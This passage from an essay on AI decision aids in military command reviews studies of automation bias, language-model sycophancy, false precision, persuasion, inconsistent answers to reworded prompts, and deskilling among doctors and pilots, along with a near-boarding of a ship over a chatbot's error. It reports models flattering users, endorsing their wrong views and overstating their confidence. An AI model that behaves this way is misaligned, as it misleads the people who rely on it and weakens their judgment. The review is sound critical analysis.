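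Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". They trusted an answer much less when it began with an expression of doubt.

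To simulate a model that expresses its confidence more accurately, the researchers selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so when they learned that the advice was doubtful, they had no better answer to replace it with. A captain in the same position could still benefit from the warning by waiting or checking another instrument.

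These models are old, and the researchers chose many questions that were hard for them. The models answered 50% to 63% correctly, so someone who knew how accurate they usually were would have overrated them here. That explains some of the overconfidence, but not why people were so poor at telling which answers were wrong. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which gives their users less practice at spotting them.

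### An echo that passes for a second opinion

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. Given 2,000 online forum posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by other members, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

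Given that last figure, the models' agreement could at most double the odds that a writer was right. Even if they sided with every writer who was in the right, they would be only about twice as likely to agree with someone in the right as with someone in the wrong (1 ÷ 0.51).

A captain who consulted a model with the same habit could easily read too much into its agreement. Suppose the captain thinks a contact is 60% likely to be hostile (odds of 1.5 to 1) and requires odds of 4 to 1 before firing. The captain describes the contact, adds "I think this is an attack", and the model agrees. If the captain treats the reply as the opinion of an independent officer who is right 80% of the time, the odds rise to 6 to 1 and the captain fires. But the model's agreement should only double the odds to 3 to 1, so the captain should hold fire.

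The captain included a guess in the question, so part of the model's answer is that guess, better worded. The model's agreement looks like an independent check because the answer also gives reasons that the captain did not supply. In the earlier example, a deferential officer repeated a machine's label to the captain, whereas here the model repeats the captain's own opinion, even when nobody else is in the room.

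Cheng and colleagues also tested how such agreement affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. Half talked to a model that the researchers had set up to endorse their actions about as often as commercial models do, and half to one set up to disapprove. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the damage.

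Participants trusted the agreeable model more and were more eager to use it again. They often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when it had only repeated their view. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, the adviser's agreement had a larger effect on people who considered it more objective.

The agreeable replies were also less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. A model that did the same with a radar contact would leave out innocent explanations, such as the pilot being busy talking to air traffic control.

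These experiments had no neutral adviser, so they do not show how far agreement alone moves people. Some of the one-point gap may come from the disapproving model moving people away from their first view. Kovach and colleagues' participants, who saw only a recommendation without arguments, hardly moved when an AI agreed with a view they already held fairly confidently. Agreement may have a stronger effect when it comes with arguments, or the effect may come from the lack of disagreement. In either case, someone who consults an agreeable model misses the correction a franker adviser would have given.

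### Confident answers about other people's intentions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use rather than laboratory chats, which last a few minutes and cover topics chosen by experimenters. They used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, all from one week in December 2025, for ones that could weaken the user's judgment. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

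Severe cases were rare. The model did something like confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having come to believe something false or having acted on it. Sharma and colleagues consider that figure a lower bound because people seldom return to a chat to report that it misled them.

For command, how the models misled people matters more than how often they did. They most often misled people through sycophantic agreement, followed by what the researchers call false precision, a specific answer to a question that nobody could answer so exactly. Outright invention was uncommon. The misleading answers were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling.

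A captain facing an unidentified aircraft similarly wants to know what its pilot intends. A model that gives a figure of "73% likely to be hostile" may have no more basis for it than the captain has. Tao's participants had the same problem when their AI put the chance of an attack at 67%.

In most of the patterns the researchers found, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Users asked for confirmation of a belief, received it and built on it, but rarely tested the belief against anything outside the chat. Through repeated reassurance, an agreeable model could gradually lead a lone officer into the "scenario fulfillment" that Fogarty saw on the Vincennes, though nobody has documented such a case.

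The technical parts of military work may be less exposed to these problems. About 8% of conversations about relationships showed moderate or severe problems of some kind, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software. The conversations came from Anthropic's consumers rather than naval officers, and some of the worst involved people in severe distress. The classifiers also made mistakes. Their ratings were within one step of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-step scale.

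### Persuasion that survives a label

A model can also argue for a view that the user did not already hold. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 models. Extra training raised the models' persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructions on how to argue raised it by as much as 27%. The most persuasive models packed their replies with facts and evidence. But where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also made the models' factual claims less accurate.

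Persuasion can also correct mistakes. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that a short conversation with a model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the effect lasted at least two months. A similar conversation might help an officer who has fixed on the wrong explanation.

Dense arguments take a long time to check, which is a problem for a hurried reader. If an answer contains ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, there is only about a 60% chance that all ten are true (0.95¹⁰). A reader with a minute to spare might check one of those claims.

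Knowing that an argument came from a machine may not reduce its influence. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave all participants replies written by an AI but told some that a person had written them. Participants who believed an AI had written the replies trusted them less and rated them lower, but the sycophantic replies changed their judgment just as much.

This result complicates the evidence for algorithm aversion. In *Black Box Warfare*, Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from an AI, but in the conflict experiment the source affected only what people thought of the adviser. This is another reason not to infer officers' behaviour from surveys of their trust in AI.

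### The same question asked another way

Two officers can describe the same situation to a model and receive opposite advice because they worded the question differently. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models' answers to moral dilemmas with those of human participants. Most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded it so that "no" meant the opposite action. The human participants did not show this bias. The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

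A model like that might answer "no" both to an officer who asks "Should I fire?" and to one who asks "Should I hold fire?" Each officer would get a coherent argument and have no reason to suspect that the wording of the question had determined the answer. Asking both questions would take only seconds and would expose the contradiction. Consistent answers would prove less, because the model could give the same wrong advice both times.

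Language models can also give inconsistent advice on military planning. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models to recommend a response to an imaginary international crisis. The recommendations sometimes had little or nothing in common. For most of the models, rewording the instructions without changing their meaning could alter the recommendation more than the randomness that developers build into a model's answers. All five models are now outdated, and the study did not assess whether the advice was bad.

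An older aid such as Aegis applies fixed criteria to a track no matter who is watching. A language model takes the user's wording as input, so a captain's fear or fatigue can affect its advice by changing how the captain phrases the question.

### What developers ask of their models

The companies that build these models know about sycophancy. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users excessively. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI instructs them not to flatter users or always agree with them, and to keep the facts in an answer the same however the user phrases the question.

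In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to encourage independent thinking over reliance, offer balanced perspectives where relevant, respect people's right to reach their own conclusions, and express no more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. A captain with nine seconds to decide might well endorse relying on a machine, but might regret relying on it when there was an hour to think.

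These documents describe the companies' aims. The best available measurements suggest that the models have fallen short of them, though none directly tests either document. Cheng and colleagues found widespread sycophancy among 11 models, including products from both companies. Steyvers and colleagues did not test Claude, but they found a gap between a model's internal confidence and its readers' confidence, which is a failure of the candour that Anthropic asks for.

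Sharma and colleagues found a reason the problem persists. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to the conversations that could weaken their judgment. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave the higher score to the answer that was worse for the user's independence. Training can therefore reward flattery even when a company has a rule against it.

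The rules may also not apply to the models that officers use. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Orland notes that Anthropic offers a customised version of Claude for American intelligence work. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial products. If so, the weaknesses researchers have measured in public models may also appear in these tools, but an armed force would need to test its own version to find out.

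### How a guess became an intelligence report

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces nearly boarded the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN article based on four unnamed sources. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment.

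The error passed through several hands, and at each step the next reader had less chance of noticing how weak the evidence was.

An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and reached a conclusion about the cargo. Mixing the sources could have made it hard to see which of them, if any, supported the conclusion.

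The analyst did not detect the mistake and then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, observes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers associate that format with an analyst who has weighed the sources, but here it came from software that can format guesses and facts equally well.

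Commanders who received the report treated it as accurate. By the time officials discovered the chatbot's part in it, aircraft were in the air and, according to two of CNN's four sources, armed personnel were getting ready to board. The officials called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

The commanders trusted a colleague's report, as the captain of the Vincennes trusted his crew. They probably did not know that a machine had identified the cargo, in which case they had no reason to make either of the usual errors, automation bias or algorithm aversion. The analyst is more likely to have shown automation bias, because the analyst seems to have accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it against the manifest.

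The missing label matters because it can lead a commander to act on a report they would otherwise have sent back for checking. Suppose nine out of ten intelligence reports rest on ordinary analysis and are right 90% of the time, while the tenth rests on an unchecked chatbot answer and is right half the time. A commander who cannot tell them apart should consider any report 86% likely to be right (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5). If boarding a foreign ship requires a report that is at least 80% likely to be right, the commander will act on all ten. If the chatbot's report were labeled, the commander would act on only the other nine.

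More readers would have helped only if one of them had gone back to the evidence, because they all relied on the same report, like a crew reading one display.

The operation was saved because the officials had time to check the manifest. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers only 15 nautical miles in an hour, so spending an hour on the check would have done little harm at any stage. The officials checked late, but they could still recall the aircraft, which the captain of the Carney could not have done with a missile.

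It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Nobody has published what the analyst asked, or whether the chatbot's answer expressed any doubt that the analyst or the second round of AI removed. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying and, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), did not specify where it was headed.

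Even the nature of the error is uncertain. The Maritime Executive calls it a hallucination, meaning that the model made something up. CNN, as quoted by Orland, says only that the chatbot "inaccurately identified the material the ship was carrying", which could also describe a model that misread a real entry in the manifest, such as a pump or valve with both civilian and nuclear uses. An analyst can catch an invented item by looking for it in the manifest, but may need to know about nuclear equipment to catch a misread one.

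One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgment, and the boarding might instead have ended in a diplomatic protest. The Maritime Executive reported that the sources also said comparable errors had happened before, so this case may be unusual mainly in how far it got. CNN found that military organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

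### The school in Minab

A strike at the start of the same war killed an estimated 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found the people responsible for the strike had missed an intelligence analyst's note that the building was a school. They also found that the military's systems did not communicate with one another.

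AI's role is in dispute. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

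Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Next Web reported this in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't measure the time anyone spent on the school, because many teams work at once and planners may have approved some of the targets long before the war. But it suggests there was little time to search for a note that was not already on the screen.

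If the note was in a database that the targeting system did not read, an officer could have checked everything on the display and still approved the strike. Anyone who took the lack of a warning to mean the building was a legitimate target would have made an omission error, like the officers of the Royal Majesty. If the note was visible and nobody read it, haste and workload are more likely causes. The public accounts do not show which happened.

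The Decoder reports that the response is to use more AI, which is meant to close the gaps that the investigation exposed. Software that searched every database for words such as "school" might well have found the analyst's note. But it would not have corrected an outdated record that nobody had annotated, and officers who came to rely on it would have one more reason to treat the absence of a warning as permission.

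## What repeated use does to judgment

An officer on deployment may use the same aid for months, which can change the officer's judgment as well as individual decisions. The officer may trust the aid more after each uneventful use, and may lose skill because the aid does the work. The officer's standard for what looks hostile can also drift towards the aid's.

Switching the aid off would show how it had changed an officer's judgment. An officer who had only come to trust the aid too much would still identify contacts well. One whose skill had faded would make more mistakes of many kinds, and one whose standards had drifted would make the same kinds of mistakes the aid makes.

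### Trust after a faultless run

Suppose an officer knows nothing about a new aid and considers every possible error rate equally likely. If the aid then gives n correct labels in a row, the estimated chance that the next one is wrong is:

1 ÷ (n + 2)

The estimated chance that the next label is wrong starts at 50% and falls to about 8% after ten correct labels, 1% after 100 and 0.3% after 300. In the earlier example, the captain had 60 seconds and could radio an aircraft before firing. The captain should radio only if the label has more than about a 2% chance of being wrong. By this formula, a captain who reasoned soundly throughout would stop radioing after 50 correct labels.

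But the formula holds only if the next contact resembles the earlier ones. Suppose one contact in 500 is of an unusual kind, and the aid mislabels half of those but makes no other mistakes. It has a 74% chance of getting through 300 contacts without an error (0.999³⁰⁰), while an aid that makes no mistakes would be certain to. A faultless run therefore raises the odds that the captain has the better aid by a factor of only 1.35 (1 ÷ 0.74). If the captain has the weaker aid and an unusual contact appears, the chance of a wrong label is 50%, but the captain estimates it at 0.3%.

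A captain who rarely checks an aid's labels finds few of its errors, so a run that looks faultless may contain mistakes. An aid that gets one label in 50 wrong makes about six mistakes in 300 labels. If mistakes come to light only through checks, a captain who checks one label in ten has a 55% chance of seeing none of them.

### Mistakes that outlast the aid

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop receiving its help. Participants looked at images of made-up tissue samples and decided whether each showed a fictitious disease, based on whether it had more dark or light cells. Some also saw a label that they believed came from an AI. The label was always wrong when one particular colour made up 60% of the image and the other 40%, and right for every other mixture.

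The table gives the share of those images that participants misclassified in two experiments, with 199 and 197 people.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: with the AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second experiment: alone in both phases | 6% | 5% |
| Third experiment: with the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third experiment: alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |

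People who had never used the AI rarely got these images wrong, so the correct answer was easy to see. Those who had used it kept making its mistake after it was gone, even in the third experiment, where they were told on screen that it was off.

People may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. Vicente and Matute also showed participants images that were exactly half dark and half light, which the AI had never labelled. People who were merely slow to start looking should have split about evenly on these. In the third experiment, participants who had already used the AI classified an average of 3.72 out of five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.65 for those who had not yet used it. This favours the explanation that people had learned a rule from the AI.

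In both experiments, people made more of these errors in the second half of their time with the AI than in the first, even though it gave wrong labels throughout. Vicente and Matute suggest that growing trust or fatigue may explain the increase. Fatigue alone is a weak explanation, because people working without the AI continued to make few errors. In the third experiment, 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

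Participants who worked alone first still ended up making the AI's mistake as often as the other group had, so officers who learn to identify contacts before they receive an aid may not be safe from its errors. But the participants had practiced on only 40 images, while officers train for years. The unaided phase also came straight after the aided one, so the experiments do not show whether the bias would last for weeks.

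*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed unintentionally after repeated exposure to an AI's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had guessed which criteria the model was using and adopted them.

### Small biases that grow

An aid's bias can come from people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot traced a slight bias from people to an AI and then to other people. Fifty participants first judged whether sets of 12 faces were more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An AI trained on their answers did so 65% of the time.

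The AI enlarged the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate answers with a 3-point bias added, its own bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it called every set of faces sad. An aid trained on crews' past identifications could have the same problem if the crews often disagreed or never found out what a contact was.

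Fifty new participants then judged 300 sets, each time giving their own answer before seeing the AI's. Before working with the AI, they had called 49.9% of the sets sad. In their own first answers, that share rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials with the AI to 61.4% in the last, about three-quarters of the way from their original rate to the AI's.

Participants' judgments did not drift this way when they saw other people's answers and knew that people had given them. The AI had a larger effect both because its answers were more biased and because participants believed they came from an AI. When participants saw the AI's answers but thought a person had given them, the rate reached only 55.3%. When they saw people's answers but thought an AI had given them, the rate rose from 49.0% to 54.6%.

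Glickman and Sharot point out that learning from an AI is rational for someone who thinks it has better judgment. In another of their experiments, people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. An accurate algorithm reduced the average error of their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while one that always guessed too high pushed their estimates upwards. The two algorithms influenced people equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. An officer who has picked up an aid's bias may therefore misjudge how much the aid has changed them.

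### What happened to 19 endoscopists

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. They averaged 27.6 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

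In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they turned it on only on randomly chosen days. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on its "off" days in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies (226 of 795) and 22.4% of the later ones (145 of 648). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

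Although the AI was turned on and off on random days, the timing of its introduction was not random, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Workload is the most obvious candidate. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said that doctors might have found fewer adenomas because they were tired or hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

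The study's figures give this objection some support. On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the AI arrived. Chance could explain that gap, but so could heavier workloads or different patients, if they had lowered detection on all days.

The fall was also larger among the five women, at 15.1 percentage points from a high starting rate of 37.5%, than among the 14 men, whose 2.9-point fall could easily be chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the centres with the highest starting rates may partly have been returning to normal after an unusually good period.

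*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review, also lists the objection that the number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the number fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, and narrowly missed statistical significance. The main measure fell by nearly the same proportion. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, which is more reassuring.

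Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors had changed their habits. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors who can count on the AI to spot growths turn their attention to other parts of the job. They consider this harmful only if nobody preserves the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, the researchers who ran the study called it hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

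### Later tests in Norway and elsewhere

A Norwegian trial has since followed doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors and counted those in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
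|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after losing the AI differed significantly from its rate before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the results make a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

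The two studies may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect might be a habit that disappears once doctors stop using AI permanently. The Norwegian trial also excluded growths under 5 millimetres. If the Polish doctors mainly missed small growths, as the steady number of advanced adenomas suggests, the same change might not have shown up in the Norwegian results.

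A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at one centre for three years. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline, and rose among those who were already good at finding adenomas. But the study team included developers of the AI, and the doctors might have improved over three years anyway.

A commander whose aid has just failed is more like the Polish doctors than the Norwegian ones, because the crew had the aid until recently and may soon have it back. Even if the cause is only a habit of waiting for the machine to point something out, that habit could endanger the ship in the first hour without the aid.

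Shorter experiments have found losses too. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), with 1,222 participants, people who lost access to an AI after 10 to 15 minutes did worse at arithmetic and reading tasks and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, though they may have been weaker or less motivated to begin with. But their scores with the AI overstated how well they would do alone, so a navy that tests its officers only with the aid may not learn what they can do without it.

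### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked with reliable automation for decades, and some of their skills seem to last longer than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, by Casner, Geven and colleagues, investigated how prolonged use of automation affected those skills. According to Werfelman's summary in *Use It or Lose It* (2015), pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments well, even if they seldom practised, but they had become worse at mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. A captain's work in a combat information centre is closer to those mental tasks than to handling a control column.

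In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Recent practice predicted the pilots' precision better than total flying experience did. Years of service may likewise be a poor predictor of how well an officer could now cope without an aid.

In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. Their performance fell below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. Those who held the certificate must once have met that standard, so their skills had probably declined, but the test could not show how much of the decline was due to automation.

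Employers can make the problem worse without meaning to. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear setting off alerts in the systems that monitor flight data. A naval officer who expected to have to justify every decision that went against an aid's advice would have a similar reason not to practise independent judgment.

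The Air France 447 crash is a doubtful example of pilots losing a skill, because they had never been taught the skill in question. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* connects the crash to skill degradation, but the passage it quotes from the accident report attributes the crash to the absence of training in flying by hand at high altitude.

### Where command intuition comes from

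Some military tasks give even less chance to practise. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real. For most officers, deciding whether to fire on an unidentified aircraft is one of these tasks.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that decision aids threaten how officers acquire judgment. They start from *coup d'œil*, the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what to do. They read Clausewitz as saying that this ability is partly talent but develops through education, experience and repeated practice in judging for oneself. An officer who defers to an aid gets less of that practice and so becomes less able to notice when the aid is wrong.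 They also worry that commanders who use similar systems will all miss the same surprises.

As evidence that deference is common, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time, even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong. Skitka's students fall in that range, but the West Point cadets switched to an AI's wrong answer only about 8% of the time. The argument therefore applies to officers who habitually defer, and it is uncertain how many do.

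The effect of repeated use also depends on what builds intuition. An aid that decides first takes away practice if intuition comes mainly from making decisions oneself, but if it comes from seeing many cases and learning how they turned out, an aid could provide more of that than an ordinary career does. Glickman and Sharot's accurate algorithm made people better at estimating on their own, and Okumura's strongest doctors improved during the years they used AI. In both cases, people kept making judgments without seeing the machine's answer. Wu and colleagues similarly found that people who worked harder on the puzzles by themselves while the AI was available gained more skill.

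Another reply is that some skills are not worth keeping. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy tells to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer handles the launch more safely. Handing over such work can free people to make decisions that require human judgment.

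How far this reply applies to command depends on how often the aid will be unavailable and what is at stake when it is. Suppose officers identify 90% of contacts correctly with an aid. Without it, they would identify 80% if they had stayed in practice, but 70% if they had come to depend on it. If the aid works 95% of the time, dependent officers are right about 89% of the time overall, compared with 80% for practised officers who have no aid. The benefit disappears only if a mistake during an outage is at least 19 times as harmful as one at other times (0.95 × 10 ÷ (0.05 × 10)). A mistake during an outage could be that harmful at sea, because an enemy may jam a ship's sensors just before attacking.

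### What researchers have measured in officers

The argument that commanders' judgment fades with repeated use of an aid rests on studies of doctors, pilots and laboratory participants. None of the military research described earlier compared the same officers' unaided judgment before and after months of using one. The West Point cadets, Israeli personnel and Australian trainees each made decisions in a single study, and Lushenko's survey recorded senior officers' attitudes.

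The inference from doctors and pilots to commanders is stronger for some parts of command than for others. Identifying an aircraft from a display resembles a doctor finding a growth on a screen, and tracking several contacts in one's head resembles a pilot navigating without a map. Guessing an enemy's intentions has no close equivalent in either profession. Doctors and pilots also do their work every day, whereas a captain may go years without a real engagement. If the aid takes over a skill during exercises, the captain would get little practice at it elsewhere.

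### Why isolation might make drift worse

Gradual drift in one's own judgment is hard to notice. Suppose an officer initially calls 10% of a certain kind of ambiguous contact hostile, while the aid calls 30% hostile. If the officer's rate moves 5% of the remaining distance towards the aid's each week, it rises by one percentage point in the first week but reaches about 25% after six months.

A colleague who had not used the aid would still say 10%, and their disagreements would reveal the change. If the colleague's opinion pulled the officer back as strongly as the aid pulled the other way, the officer would never go beyond 20%. A colleague who had used the same aid for the same six months would have drifted too, so the two would keep agreeing. An officer in a full combat information centre where everyone uses the same aid could therefore be as isolated in this respect as a pilot flying alone.

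The idea that isolation makes this drift worse is a hypothesis. Glickman and Sharot showed that judgments can drift, but they did not vary whether participants could compare answers with someone who had never seen the AI. Their results also suggest that a colleague might do little to correct the drift, since participants changed their answers only 11% of the time when a person disagreed with them, about a third as often as when an AI did. A direct test would give every participant the same biased aid for several weeks, pair only some of them with a partner who had never used it, and then compare how the two groups judged without the aid.

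## Ways to keep judgment independent

A colleague who has never used the aid can reveal how far an officer's judgment has drifted, but many isolated commanders don't have one. Other safeguards change what the aid displays, how officers train or which rules they follow. Researchers have tested several of these, mostly on doctors and members of the public.

A useful safeguard for an isolated commander must address the real cause of the error, work in trials, and cause little delay or loss of accuracy. Ideally, the commander can also use it without anyone else's help.

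| Safeguard | What it acts on | Can a person use it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own judgment first | Moving too far towards the advice | Yes, if the aid can hide its label |
| Delaying or withholding the recommendation | Accepting advice without examining the evidence | Yes, if the aid allows it |
| Showing conditions instead of commands | Acting before noticing a mistake | Yes |
| Showing confidence, sources or reasons | Not knowing when the aid is likely to be wrong | Yes |
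| Generating a counter-argument | Considering too few explanations | Yes, with suitable software |
| Training and exercises with planted errors | Not checking | Yes, once trained |
| Practice without the aid | Loss of skill | Yes |
| Accountability | Lack of effort | Yes |
| A second judge or remote reviewer | Errors that everyone at one display shares | No |
| A duty to voice dissent | Objections that never reach the commander | No |
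| Rules set in advance | Lack of time to think | Yes |

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some designs make people stop and think before they can accept a machine's answer. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

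In an early test with AI advice, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

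| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut the share of people who followed wrong advice by a quarter, but people without AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over waiting.

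Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do worse with designs they trusted and liked more, so a navy that chose its displays based on crews' preferences could pick the more dangerous ones.

Later trials have produced conflicting results on the value of deciding before consulting an AI. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), an experiment with 130 people, those who attempted an answer before using a generative AI did better than those who had the AI from the start and those who had none. Those who attempted an answer first also asked the AI more questions.

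Doctors in one trial did at least as well when they saw the AI's diagnosis before forming their own. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see a language model's diagnosis either before or after making their own. Scores averaged 85% for the doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis first and 82% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

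The likely reason is that the AI was better than the doctors. It scored nearly 90% by itself, while the doctors averaged 75% before they saw its advice. When the AI is more accurate than the person, shielding the person's judgment from its advice reduces accuracy. Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors in the AI's answers, so their trial does not show which order protects better against wrong advice.

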